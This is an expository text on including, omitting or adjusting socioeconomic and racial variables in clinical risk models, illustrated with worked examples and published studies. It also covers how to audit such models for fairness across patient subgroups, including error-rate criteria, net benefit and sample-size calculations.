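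Paulus and Kent make a similar distinction for loans. A bank may use income and assets to predict default, although both are correlated with race, but it would be wrong to add race even if that made the predictions more accurate. Income has an obvious causal link to repayment, but in medicine such a link is not enough to make a variable fair. Goodman and colleagues mention poor nutrition and the cost of travelling to follow-up visits among the possible reasons why cancer patients die sooner. If these reasons are right, poverty is a cause of poor survival, but using it in a model to withhold treatment would still punish people for being poor.

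A developer who removes race from a model and adds a neighbourhood index may restore part of the information they removed. Rajkomar and colleagues describe how zoning laws and discrimination in mortgage lending concentrated Black Americans in poor urban housing, so an American ZIP code carries information about race as well as income. Household income is easier to justify as a variable, but hospitals seldom have it.

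American antidiscrimination rules for health care cover race, sex, age and disability, among other traits, but not poverty. France and the Netherlands restrict the collection of data on race, so socioeconomic measures are one of the few ways to find out whether a model fails disadvantaged patients there. The GUIDE panel states that its deliberations reflect American conditions and are unlikely to apply in the same way to other countries.

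Socioeconomic variables also change in ways that race does not. A person who becomes too ill to work may lose their job, income and private insurance within a year, so the insurance type on record can be a result of the illness the model is supposed to predict. The National Academies set a condition for hospital scores that a variable should exist before care begins. A useful equivalent for a clinical model is to record insurance or income before the illness starts.

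The GUIDE panel also objects that a single weight for a racial group hides the differences between its members. This objection applies more strongly to a deprivation index, because many people with high scores are not poor themselves. A well-off resident of a poor district cannot correct the score the way a patient can correct a wrongly recorded race, because the score is attached to the address.

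## Methods for handling a socioeconomic variable

Developers who know why deprivation predicts an outcome, and how staff will use the prediction, can do more than include or exclude the variable. They can use it to fit the model but not to make predictions, remove information about it from the other predictors, give some patients' records more weight, or change the outcome the model predicts. Papers often don't report even whether such a variable was included. In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that only 62 of 467 papers stated whether a sensitive variable such as race or income was among the predictors.

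An invented example makes the options easier to compare. Suppose a score for how ill patients will be next year follows a simple rule:

outcome score = 2 × risk factor + 1 × deprivation

Each variable is 1 for patients who have the characteristic and 0 for those who don't. Of 1,000 patients, 400 have the risk factor, and 60% of them are deprived, compared with 10% of the other 600.

| | Deprived | Affluent |
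|---|---|---|
| With the risk factor | 240 patients, score 3 | 160 patients, score 2 |
| Without it | 60 patients, score 1 | 540 patients, score 0 |

A clinic offers treatment to anyone with a predicted score of 2.5 or more, so it should treat the 240 deprived patients who have the factor and nobody else. Real outcomes are noisier than this, and in a logistic model the calculations below hold only approximately.

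### Including the variable

A regression on both the risk factor and deprivation recovers their weights of 2 and 1. A deprived patient with the factor scores 3.0, an affluent patient with it scores 2.0, and the clinic treats the right people. For this to work on new patients, the label must be correct and the effect of deprivation must stay the same, neither of which developers can assume. The risk factor must also mean the same thing in both groups.

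Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted ten-year bowel cancer risk for 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, most of whom had joined the study through community health centres. One predictor was a family history of the disease. Black participants reported a family history less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and answered "don't know" more often (7.2% against 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed bowel cancer.

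The researchers compared a model without race to one that added a weight for being Black and an interaction between race and family history. The interaction meant that family history could count for more in one group than in the other. The table gives the odds of cancer in each model, relative to a person with no known family history (a white person, in the model with race).

| | No known family history | Known family history |
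|---|---|---|
| Model without race | 1 | 1.26 |
| Model with race, white participants | 1 | 1.80 |
| Model with race, Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A known family history raised the odds by 80% for white participants but made almost no difference for Black participants. The model without race could use only one weight for family history, and it underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for white ones. The model with race was better calibrated for both groups, though the overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. Black participants made up 69.1% of the cohort. Their share of the half with the highest predicted risk was 66.1% under the model without race and 74.4% under the model with race.

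Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to poorer recording of family history. That fits the missing effect in the last row, but it explains little of the rise in the Black share of high-risk participants. If every Black participant who answered "don't know" had an affected relative, and this raised their odds 1.8 times, the average odds among Black participants with no known history would be about 6% higher. The model's estimate is 38% higher. Some who answered "no" will also have been wrong, but a great many would have to be wrong to close that gap. Zink and colleagues also mention access to screening and the environment as causes. So the race term probably corrected a general underprediction more than it made up for errors in family history.

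The same technique would work for deprivation. If clinics recorded the risk factor in only half of the 240 deprived patients who have it, the other 120 would be counted among the deprived patients without it, raising that group's average score from 1 to 2.33. Unlike a model with one weight for each variable, a model with an interaction between deprivation and the recorded risk factor can learn that a blank record is less reassuring for a deprived patient than for an affluent one.

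### Leaving it out

Without deprivation, the regression has only the risk factor to work with. Patients with the factor have an average score of 2.6 and patients without it an average of 0.1, so the model gives the factor a weight of 2.5 instead of 2. The factor has absorbed part of the effect of deprivation, because people who have it are more often deprived. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size follows from a short formula:

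weight without deprivation = b₁ + b₂ × (p₁ − p₀)

Here b₁ is the factor's own weight, b₂ is the weight of deprivation, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of deprived people among patients with and without the factor. In the example, the factor's weight in a model without deprivation is 2 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2.5. For a predictor measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, the slope from a regression of deprivation on that predictor replaces p₁ − p₀. Omitting deprivation leaves the predictor's weight unchanged only if deprivation has no effect of its own or is not associated with the predictor.

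The clinic now treats all 400 patients with the factor, including 160 affluent patients whose true scores are below its threshold. The absorbed effect also does not fully replace the socioeconomic variable. The average predicted score is 2.1 for deprived patients, whose true average is 2.6, and 0.67 for affluent patients, whose true average is 0.46. If the clinic lowered its threshold to 1, it would still miss the 60 deprived patients without the factor, whose predicted score is 0.1.

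Omitting a socioeconomic variable does not hide who is deprived, because other predictors can reveal it. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation with three yes-or-no predictors in which the outcome depended on whether the first two matched. Both were distributed differently in the two groups. Dropping one of them and refitting the model didn't reduce the discrimination, because the two acted jointly as a proxy. A developer who deletes ZIP code but keeps car ownership and housing tenure could have the same problem.

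*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of leaving race and ethnicity out of a model that estimates a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer. The study used mammography records of 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. The estimate helps a woman and her doctor choose between yearly and two-yearly screening and decide whether to add other scans. Among women screened yearly, the version without race predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers than Black women had and 28% more than Asian women had. The same arithmetic applies to leaving out deprivation.

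Among women who developed an advanced cancer, removing race from the model lowered the share classed as intermediate or high risk from 75.3% to 47.5% for Black women and raised it from 6.1% to 16.7% for Asian women. The overall AUC barely changed (0.682 with race and 0.677 without), and among Black women it was very slightly higher without race. The model with race predicted exactly the observed number of cancers in every group, but a logistic regression with a term for each group always does this on the data used to fit it, so the match is weak evidence of calibration in new patients.

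Including race also has a drawback. It puts 58.5% of all Black women in the two highest risk classes, compared with 24.1% when race is left out. Even in the highest class, the average six-year risk of advanced cancer is below 1%, so nearly all of these women would have extra scans, and some would have biopsies, without developing an advanced cancer.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, followed 4,230 patients in southern California after bowel cancer surgery. They flagged anyone with a predicted three-year risk of recurrence of 5% or more. They set the threshold low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table compares models with and without race and ethnicity.

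| | False negative rate, without / with | False positive rate, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% |
| All | 7.2% / 7.3% | 68.2% / 69.9% |

Leaving out race made the model miss more recurrences in the three minority groups. But the total hardly changed, so including race mainly moved the missed recurrences from minority patients to white patients. The counts are also small. About 120 Hispanic patients had a recurrence, so when including race cut the share missed from 12.0% to 9.2%, the difference was three or four people. Net benefit was higher without race for white and Black patients and higher with race for the other two groups. For Hispanic patients, testing everybody did better than any of the models.

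Khor and colleagues also tried letting every weight differ by race, and fitting a separate model for each group. Both approaches ranked patients less accurately, lowering the AUC from 0.75 to 0.73. In the model with race-specific weights, the calibration slope for Asian patients was 0.58. A correct slope is 1, and a lower one means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Asian patients had only about 60 recurrences, too few to support their own set of weights. A separate model for the poorest fifth of patients could have the same problem, so it is worth counting the events in that fifth before fitting one.

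Developers can also replace a coarse group variable with the things it stands for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) sets out a procedure. Researchers assemble reference cohorts, choose variables relevant to the outcome, identify which explain the differences between groups, fit models without each demographic variable, and compare these with the original on familiar and unfamiliar data. The paper tests the procedure on lung function, which many equations adjust for race. After adjustment for age and sex, participants of "other or unknown" race differed by 445 ml in UK Biobank and by 695 ml in an American survey. A fixed correction learned from one cohort would be wrong by 250 ml in the other, though such a mixed category is bound to contain different people in the two countries. If deprivation in the example stood for damp housing, a question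 about damp would give the 3.0 to the patients who live with it, whatever their postcode.

### Using the variable for fitting and averaging over it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a compromise between including and excluding a contentious variable, intended for companies and agencies that set prices or decide eligibility. The developer fits the model with the variable included, so that omitting it does not bias the other weights, and then makes every prediction as if the person had the average value of that variable.

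In the example, the first step gives the risk factor its true weight of 2. The second step adds the average effect of deprivation to every patient's score, which is 0.3 because 30% of the patients are deprived. A patient with the risk factor scores 2.3 and a patient without it scores 0.3, whether or not they are deprived. In a logistic model, the developer would predict each patient's risk twice, once as deprived and once as affluent, and average the two predictions with weights of 30% and 70%.

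Pope and Sydnor's averaging method gives a patient with the risk factor a score 0.3 points below the 2.6 from the model without deprivation. Those 0.3 points reflect the factor's association with deprivation, which economists call the proxy effect. The method removes this effect while keeping the risk factor. If a developer dropped the factor as well as deprivation because the two are associated, everyone would score 1.1, and the mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and true scores) would be 1.65. It is 0.21 with averaging and 0.15 when only deprivation is left out.

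Averaging deliberately makes predictions less accurate than omission does. It suits cases where deprivation predicts the outcome for reasons the score should not reflect, such as the Chicago hospital's forecasts of length of stay. In the clinic example, though, it works badly because no patient's score reaches 2.5. The clinic would treat nobody, including the 240 people who need treatment.

The method also depends on measuring deprivation accurately. Suppose developers have only an area index that misclassifies one person in five in both the deprived and affluent groups. The regression then gives the factor a weight of 2.37, which removes only a quarter of the excess weight, and a patient with the factor scores 2.52 after averaging instead of 2.3. Real area measures can be much less accurate, as the earlier comparison of American census tracts with household income showed.

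### Removing deprivation from the other predictors

A stricter approach is to regress each predictor on deprivation before fitting the model and keep only the residual, which is the difference between a patient's value and the average for that patient's group. In the example, 80% of deprived patients have the risk factor, so a deprived patient with it has a residual of 0.2. Among affluent patients, 23% have the risk factor, so an affluent patient with it has a residual of 0.77.

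Fitting the outcome to these residuals gives a baseline of 1.1 and a weight of 2. Both groups now have an average predicted score of 1.1, so the average score does not differ by deprivation. But deprived patients score 1.5 with the factor and −0.5 without it, while affluent patients with the factor score 2.64. The clinic treats the 160 affluent patients with the factor, whose true score is 2, and turns away the 240 deprived patients with the factor, whose true score is 3.

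Residuals, the differences between patients' values and their group's average, make sense for a predictor whose level mostly reflects access to care. If affluent patients see a doctor six times a year on average and poor patients three times, five visits are unusually many for a poor patient and fewer than normal for an affluent one, so the residual is a better sign of illness than the raw count. Residuals are misleading for a risk factor that makes people ill to the same extent in both groups, however common it is in each.

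*Impartial Predictive Modeling* offers a framework for making the predictions of any kind of model impartial towards chosen characteristics. The paper argues that the sensitive characteristics come from outside the model, so the statistical task is only to ensure impartiality towards them. The example shows how much depends on the people who choose those characteristics. Unlike the previous two methods, the framework also requires each patient's deprivation to be known at the time of prediction.

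A related tool, the Disparate Impact Remover, shifts the values of each predictor to make their distributions in the two groups more alike, while keeping the order of patients within each group. Yeh and colleagues applied it to their heart failure models, using race and ethnicity as the group variable. In one type of heart failure, the ratio of the false negative rate for Black patients to the rate for white patients rose from 0.78 to 0.87 after the adjustment.

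The ratio moved closer to 1, but Black patients started with the lower rate of missed cases, so it could have risen because the model missed fewer white patients or because it missed more Black patients. The main results give only the ratios, so they don't show which happened. The test set for this type of heart failure also had only about 280 patients, so a few patients could account for the change.

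### Reweighting the training data

A developer can change how much each patient's record counts when the model is fitted, instead of changing the predictors. The simplest reason to do this is that some patients are missing from the data. Suppose half of the deprived patients are missing. Among patients with the factor, the deprived share would fall from 60% to 43%, and a model without deprivation would give patients with the factor a score of 2.43 instead of 2.6. Counting every remaining deprived patient twice restores the 2.6. This works only if the deprived patients in the data resemble the missing ones, and people who never see a doctor may well differ from those who do.

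Weighting the patients can also remove the link between the risk factor and deprivation. The developer gives each of the four kinds of patient a weight so that 30% of patients are deprived both among those with the factor and among those without it. A model without deprivation then learns a coefficient of 2 for the factor and gives a deprived patient with it a score of 2.3, the same score as averaging gives. The drawback is that each of the 60 deprived patients without the factor counts three times, so in real data any oddity in their records would have three times the influence.

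Neither kind of weighting helps much when the model already includes the right variables, because such a model already fits both groups. If the model lacks them, weighting only changes which group has the smaller errors. Giving deprived patients half of the total weight, for instance, would raise the score of everyone with the factor to 2.78, which is closer to the truth for deprived patients and further from it for affluent ones.

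Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, tested rebalancing by outcome instead of by group. Their score uses only age, sex, race and social information to predict whether an adult will be hospitalised within a year. Only 4.2% of the 17,857 patients were. The researchers trained one version on the unaltered data, one with hospitalised patients' records duplicated until the two outcomes were equally common, and one with other patients' records discarded to reach the same balance.

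| Training data | False negative rate, Hispanic patients | False negative rate, white patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.99 |
| Duplicated | 77.1% | 53.1% | 1.46 |
| Discarded | 53.6% | 38.8% | 1.37 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that the unchanged data gave the most balanced results and the highest AUC (0.671). That balance is worthless, because the model missed almost every hospitalised patient in both groups. Discarding records widened the gap between the groups, but Hispanic patients were far better off because the model then found 46% of their cases instead of 1%.

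Most of the improvement probably comes from higher predicted risks rather than from a fairer model. Making the outcomes equally common multiplies the odds of admission in the training data by about 23, so a patient with the average risk of 4.2% gets a predicted risk of 50%. The ranking of patients changes little (the AUC was 0.669 after records were discarded), but many more exceed any given threshold. Lowering the original model's threshold would have had a similar effect without making the predicted risks useless as probabilities.

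The records listed 99.9% of patients as having no insurance payer and had no information on drug use for anyone, so two of the score's thirteen predictors were practically constant and could contribute little to its predictions.

### Penalising a model that reveals deprivation

Images and free text can reveal social position, as the chest X-rays did with insurance type, but they have no socioeconomic column to delete or clean. Developers can instead change the model's internal features, the numbers a neural network computes from its input to make a prediction.

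In adversarial debiasing, developers train a second network, the adversary, to predict each patient's group from the features the first network learns. They train the first network both to predict the outcome well and to make the adversary's predictions inaccurate. A weight, usually written λ, sets the importance of the second goal. Developers need each patient's group during training but not afterwards.

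In the example, the risk factor itself reveals deprivation. Someone who guesses "deprived" for every patient with the factor is right about 780 of the 1,000 patients, while always guessing "affluent" is right about 700. To defeat the adversary completely, the model would have to ignore the factor and give everyone 1.1. Developers therefore often accept a softer penalty, for example:

loss = mean squared error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

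With λ = 1, the factor's weight falls from 2.5 to 1.06. A patient with the factor scores 1.74 and a patient without it 0.68, and the difference between the average scores of deprived and affluent patients shrinks from 1.43 to 0.61. Yet the deprived patients' real average is 2.14 points higher than the affluent patients'. Using the penalty assumes that such a difference is an error or an injustice that the score should not reproduce. If deprived patients are in fact more ill, the penalized score understates how ill they are.

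The smaller gap can also make the scores seem more private than they are. Anyone who sees a score of 1.74 still knows that the patient has the factor and is probably deprived. In a real network, by contrast, an adversary may fail to recover the group because it is too simple, and a better one might still succeed.

Yeh and colleagues used adversarial debiasing on the other type of heart failure, where it reduced the ratio of false negative rates between Hispanic and white patients from 1.22 to 0.99. This is the more encouraging of their two results because the method appears to have helped the group with more missed cases, although the ratio would also fall if the rate for white patients rose. The original 1.22 was already within the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that the researchers treat as fair. They tried three methods and highlighted the one that worked for each gap, which makes chance findings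 more likely in small samples. All three methods reduced the model's discrimination somewhat. The third, calibrated equalised odds, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output separately for each group.

### Replacing the label

All the methods so far assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. Suppose the records capture only 60% of deprived patients' illness because of undertesting and low spending. A deprived patient with the factor then has a recorded score of 1.8, below the affluent patient's 2.0. A model with deprivation and an interaction reproduces the 1.8 exactly and appears to fit the test data perfectly. Leaving deprivation out raises the score only to 1.88, and averaging over it raises the score only to 1.94.

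Replacing the label with one that measures illness equally well in both groups brings the score back to 3.0, without changing the predictors or the fitting method. Obermeyer's team did this when they trained the care-management algorithm on chronic conditions instead of cost.

The new label needs the same scrutiny as the old one. Counts of chronic conditions still omit undiagnosed illness. Blood tests taken from everyone are better, but few health systems have them, and a model trained only on people who volunteered for testing may not suit those who didn't. Ladin and colleagues consider label bias especially dangerous because the usual measures of performance can't detect it. Developers should therefore check the label before comparing any of the other methods, since a comparison against a faulty label will favour the model that best reproduces its faults.

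### Constraining only the unfair paths

Deprivation may affect an outcome in several ways, and people may object to only some of them. Suppose the risk factor in the example is smoking, and the direct effect of deprivation comes from late referral to specialists:

deprivation → smoking → outcome

deprivation → late referral → outcome

Path-specific counterfactual fairness scores a patient as if they had been affluent along the unfair causal paths only. The developer draws the diagram, decides with others which arrows are unfair, estimates the strength of each arrow, and predicts with the patient's status set to affluent along the unfair ones. If only the path through late referral is unfair, a deprived smoker loses the 1 point for deprivation, keeps the 2 points for smoking, and scores 2.0.

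If people judge the path through smoking unfair as well, the developer has to work out whether this particular smoker would have smoked if affluent, which no data can show. In the example, 80% of deprived and 23% of affluent patients smoke. Even if the diagram is right and deprivation causes the whole difference, the share of deprived smokers who would still have smoked if affluent could be anything from 4% to 29%. It is 29% if none of the deprived non-smokers would have smoked if affluent, and 4% if all of them would have. The patient's fair score is therefore between 0.07 and 0.57, depending on which assumption the developer makes.

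*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) notes that evaluating path-specific effects is tedious in practice and proposes a narrower constraint. It allows the model to use a variable that a proxy influences, but only with weights that cancel the proxy's influence. Take missed appointments as the variable and distance from the clinic as the proxy. If every 10 km causes half a missed appointment a year, the model may use this quantity:

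missed appointments − 0.05 × distance in km

One method subtracts the missed appointments attributed to distance from a patient's total before making a prediction. If living 20 km away accounts for one missed appointment, a patient at that distance who missed three counts as having missed two. Moving the patient closer to the clinic would lower the total and the subtracted amount equally, so the prediction would not change. This method needs a good causal estimate of the effect of distance, which a plain regression may not supply because people who live far from the clinic differ in other ways too.

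Causal constraints suit decisions in which a high score disadvantages the patient, such as double-booking an appointment, but they are a poor guide to treatment. The deprived smoker with a fair score of 0.57 still has a true score of 3, and a clinic using the fair score would withhold treatment because the patient would have been healthier without the deprivation.

### Matching the method to the decision

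Developers can combine these methods, for example by replacing a faulty label and then including deprivation. The table shows each method's score for the deprived patient with the risk factor, whose true score is 3.

| Method | Score | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Include the variable | 3.0 | The label is sound, and a high score brings care that fits the patient's own risk |
| Leave it out | 2.6 | The variable barely changes any group's predictions, or staff won't have it when they use the model |
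| Fit with it, then average over it | 2.3 | Deprivation predicts the outcome for reasons the score should not pass on, and the data measure it well |
| Remove it from the other predictors | 1.5 | A predictor's level mostly reflects access to care, as with the number of visits |
| Reweight the data | 2.6, up from 2.43 | The training data contain too few deprived patients, and those present resemble the missing ones |
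| Penalise features that reveal it | 1.7 | The inputs are images or text, and the difference between groups is an artefact |
| Replace the label | 3.0, up from 1.8 | The records understate illness in one group, and a better measure exists |
| Constrain the unfair paths | 2.0 | A high score harms the patient, and people agree on the causes and on which are unfair |

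## Measuring error rates in each subgroup

Whichever method a developer chooses, seeing its effect on poor patients requires splitting the results by group. In a subgroup audit, the auditor groups patients with recorded outcomes by a socioeconomic variable and compares the model's errors or calibration across the groups.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts by choosing the groups, ideally before seeing any results. The groups are usually based on insurance type or fifths of a deprivation index. An imprecise variable makes gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose a model misses 40% of the poor patients who have the outcome and 20% of the better-off ones. If one in five of these patients in each group defined by an area index belongs in the other, the audit will show 36% and 24%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

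The auditor next sets the threshold, which should be the score at which staff act. Researchers often choose the score that maximises Youden's index instead. This index is 1 minus the false negative rate minus the false positive rate, so it gives the two error rates equal weight, which few clinics would do. *Precision risk assessment for pediatric hospitalization using address-level data in Cincinnati, Ohio* (Hartlage, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this cut-off to audit a model that scores every home address for the risk that a child living there will be admitted to hospital. If a programme takes the top 3% of scores, as the care-management programme did, the auditor has to rank all patients together, because ranking each group separately would automatically select 3% of every group.

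The auditor then counts the errors. In this hypothetical audit, the affluent group has the same figures as the 1,000 patients in the earlier threshold example, and the deprived group has twice as much illness.

| | Deprived group | Affluent group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Have the outcome, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 80 | 90 |
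| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The last steps are to put an uncertainty interval around each rate and compare the groups. A ratio and a difference can give opposite impressions. Rates of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 2 but differ by only one percentage point. The hospitalisation score that missed almost everyone had rates of 99.8% and 98.9%, a ratio close to 1. It is therefore best to publish the rates themselves.

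### Four criteria and why they conflict

Auditors can compare groups on several criteria. In the formulas, Y is 1 for a patient who has the outcome, F is 1 for a patient the model flags, R is the predicted risk, and the vertical bar means "among". A and B are any two groups.

Equal false negative rates, which researchers also call equal opportunity:

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, B)

Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates:

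P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, B)

Calibration within groups, for every level of risk r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, B) = r

Equal positive predictive value, or predictive parity:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, B)

The model in the table satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity, and the reason is the difference in prevalence, the share of each group that has the outcome:

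positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, a prevalence of 20% in the deprived group means that 67% of its flags are correct (0.16 / 0.24). A prevalence of 10% in the other group means that 47% are correct (0.08 / 0.17). The difference comes entirely from prevalence. To lower the deprived group's figure to 47% without changing its sensitivity, the model would have to flag 180 of every 800 healthy people in that group instead of 80, which is a false positive rate of 22.5%. The groups can have the same error rates and the same proportion of correct flags only if they have the same prevalence or the model makes no false positives.

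Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of either 30% or 5%, both figures are exactly right in both groups, and staff flag the people at 30%.

| | Deprived group | Affluent group |
|---|---|---|
| People at 30% risk, all flagged | 600 | 200 |
| People at 5% risk, none flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Have the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Have the outcome, not flagged | 20 | 40 |
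| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 52.5% | 15.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated and the positive predictive values match, yet the model misses four times as large a share of cases among affluent people as among deprived people, because affluent people with the outcome are more often at low risk. To bring the affluent group's false negative rate down to 10%, staff would have to flag 600 of the 800 affluent people at 5% risk but none of the 400 deprived people at the same risk.

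The same thing happens with real patients. Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, audited a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within six months, so that doctors can offer them palliative care. The audit covered 58,464 admissions to three urban hospitals in 2017. The false negative rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients (95% interval 2.3 to 7.8), and the false positive rate was 6.0 points lower (5.2 to 6.7). The pattern was similar for patients with Medicaid or no insurance on record, and for those living in ZIP codes of low socioeconomic status. The C-statistic and calibration did not differ consistently between groups, so an audit of only those measures would have missed the differences in error rates.

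Accuracy was 5.1 points higher for Black patients, although the model missed a larger share of their deaths, because it made fewer errors among survivors, who greatly outnumber deaths. If 8% of each group died, for example, 6.0 fewer errors per 100 survivors and 4.9 more errors per 100 deaths would raise accuracy by 5.1 points.

Teeple and colleagues think age may explain part of the gap. The model weights age heavily, and the Black patients were younger on average. If so, fewer of them reached the threshold, as in the calibrated example, and more of those who died had a low score.

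### Choosing a criterion to fit the decision

No model can meet all these criteria when prevalence differs, so the auditor has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on what staff do with a flag. When a flag leads to an offer of help, such as a palliative care consultation or a phone call, the main harm falls on people the model misses, so the false negative rate matters most. Double-booking patients flagged as likely no-shows harms those who would have turned up, so the false positive rate matters more. A patient deciding whether to take a statin needs an accurate risk estimate, so calibration near the treatment threshold matters most. If every flag leads to an invasive test, the positive predictive value is the share of those tests that find the condition.

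Any fault in the label affects all four criteria. One alternative is demographic parity, which compares only the share of each group that the model flags (24% and 17% in the first table). It needs no label, but under it a difference is unfair even when one group is more ill.

Researchers who compare groups mostly compare how well a model performs in each. Of the 467 papers that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 435 compared groups. Of these, 80% compared performance measures such as sensitivity or calibration, and 31% compared the share of each group that was flagged. Race was the most common grouping (56% of all 467 papers), followed by sex (52%), age (30%), and socioeconomic status.

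### Comparing benefits and harms

An auditor can also estimate how much good it does to act on the score in each group. The simplest measure is net benefit, which the diabetes researchers used. A doctor who treats patients from a 10% risk accepts nine needless treatments for every case treated, so net benefit counts each true positive as one and subtracts one ninth for each false positive. In the first table, net benefit per 1,000 people is 160 − 80/9, or about 151, in the deprived group and 80 − 90/9, or 70, in the affluent group. A perfect model would achieve 200 and 100. The model's errors therefore reduce net benefit by about 49 in the deprived group and 30 in the affluent group. The error rates are identical, but more people in the deprived group are ill, so the model misses more cases there.

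Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, object that net benefit simply adds up gains and costs, so it cannot represent someone who is averse to risk. They instead draw the whole decision as a tree, find every way it can end, and give each ending a utility, a number for how good or bad it is:

expected utility = sum of (probability of each ending × its utility)

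A model is fair in this sense if the average expected utility is the same in each group.

They tested the idea on UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. Children that young can't give a urine sample on request, so a doctor may have to insert a catheter. The calculator recommends a catheter when the risk is at least 2%. Once the urine results are in, a companion model recommends antibiotics when the risk is at least 5%. The 2018 version used race (Black or not) as a predictor. The 2022 version replaced it with the child's history of urinary tract infections and the duration of the fever.

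Dropping race made sensitivity significantly more equal between Black children and others. Average expected utility barely changed (0.9504 before and 0.9499 after). The gap in expected utility between the groups shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but this change was not significant (p = 0.44). Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not bring fairer outcomes.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The reported change in the gap, 0.0083, is three times its standard deviation of 0.0027, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.44. The utilities are based on what insurers and families might pay, so they count a child's pain only to the extent that it has a monetary value. The new version also changed many recommendations. Among Black children, it added a catheter recommendation for 27 and removed one for 7. Among the remaining children, it added 8 and removed 35.

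Still, two groups with equal error rates can fare differently once staff act on the predictions. The hard part is setting the utilities, which may depend on social position. A false alarm that leads to an unpaid day off work costs an hourly worker more than a salaried one, and a decision tree that uses the same utilities for everyone leaves out this difference.

### How many patients an audit needs

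Most audits of deprived groups have too few cases to say much. The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate is:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

For a false negative rate, n is the number of people in the group who have the outcome, which can be a small part of the group. With 50 cases and a false negative rate of 30%, the interval is about ±13 points, so the true rate could be from 17% to 43%. With 500 cases, it is about ±4 points. If one patient in ten has the outcome, a group needs about 500 patients to have 50 cases and about 5,000 to have 500.

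Comparing two groups takes more. The number of cases that each group needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false negative rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. To detect a gap between 30% and 35%, an auditor needs about 1,370 cases in each group, or 13,700 patients per group if one in ten has the outcome. Detecting a gap between 30% and 40% takes only about 350 cases per group. Even with unlimited cases from the affluent group, the auditor would need about 710 from the deprived group to detect the five-point gap.

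In the palliative care audit, the interval for the difference in false positive rates was 1.5 points wide, while the interval for false negative rates was 5.5 points wide because far fewer patients died than survived.

The test set in *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* (Lee and Jun, 2026) was large but included few cases from the poorest group. The model predicts low blood sodium in older people from South Korean insurance claims. Of the 648,586 people in the test set, 686 had the condition on record. Medical Aid, the scheme for people on low incomes, covered 46,001 of the people tested but only 82 of the cases. At its threshold, the model missed 37% of cases overall. If it missed the same share in the Medical Aid group, the 95% confidence interval based on 82 cases would be about ±10 percentage points.

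Lee and Jun compared only calibration and the C-statistic, not error rates. The C-statistic was 0.669 for Medical Aid (0.612 to 0.722) and 0.747 for people with ordinary health insurance (0.727 to 0.766). They attribute the difference mainly to a narrower spread of risk among Medical Aid members, because the C-statistic was similarly low among people aged 75 or over (0.675) and those with the most other illnesses (0.665). People who are all old and ill are harder to rank by risk. This explanation is plausible, but a direct test would compare Medical Aid members with other people of the same age and health.

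They also report that calibration held in every group after they corrected the model's baseline. Yet the largest remaining error was among people aged 65 to 69, whose predicted risk was about 1.5 times the observed risk. They sensibly did not interpret results for any group with fewer than 30 cases, which excluded the veterans' scheme, with 15.

### Many groups and many comparisons

If a model has the same error rates in every group, an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. This chance grows as the auditor checks more groups or repeats the same comparisons every month.

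The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is below 5% × its rank / the number of comparisons, and counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant findings to 5%.

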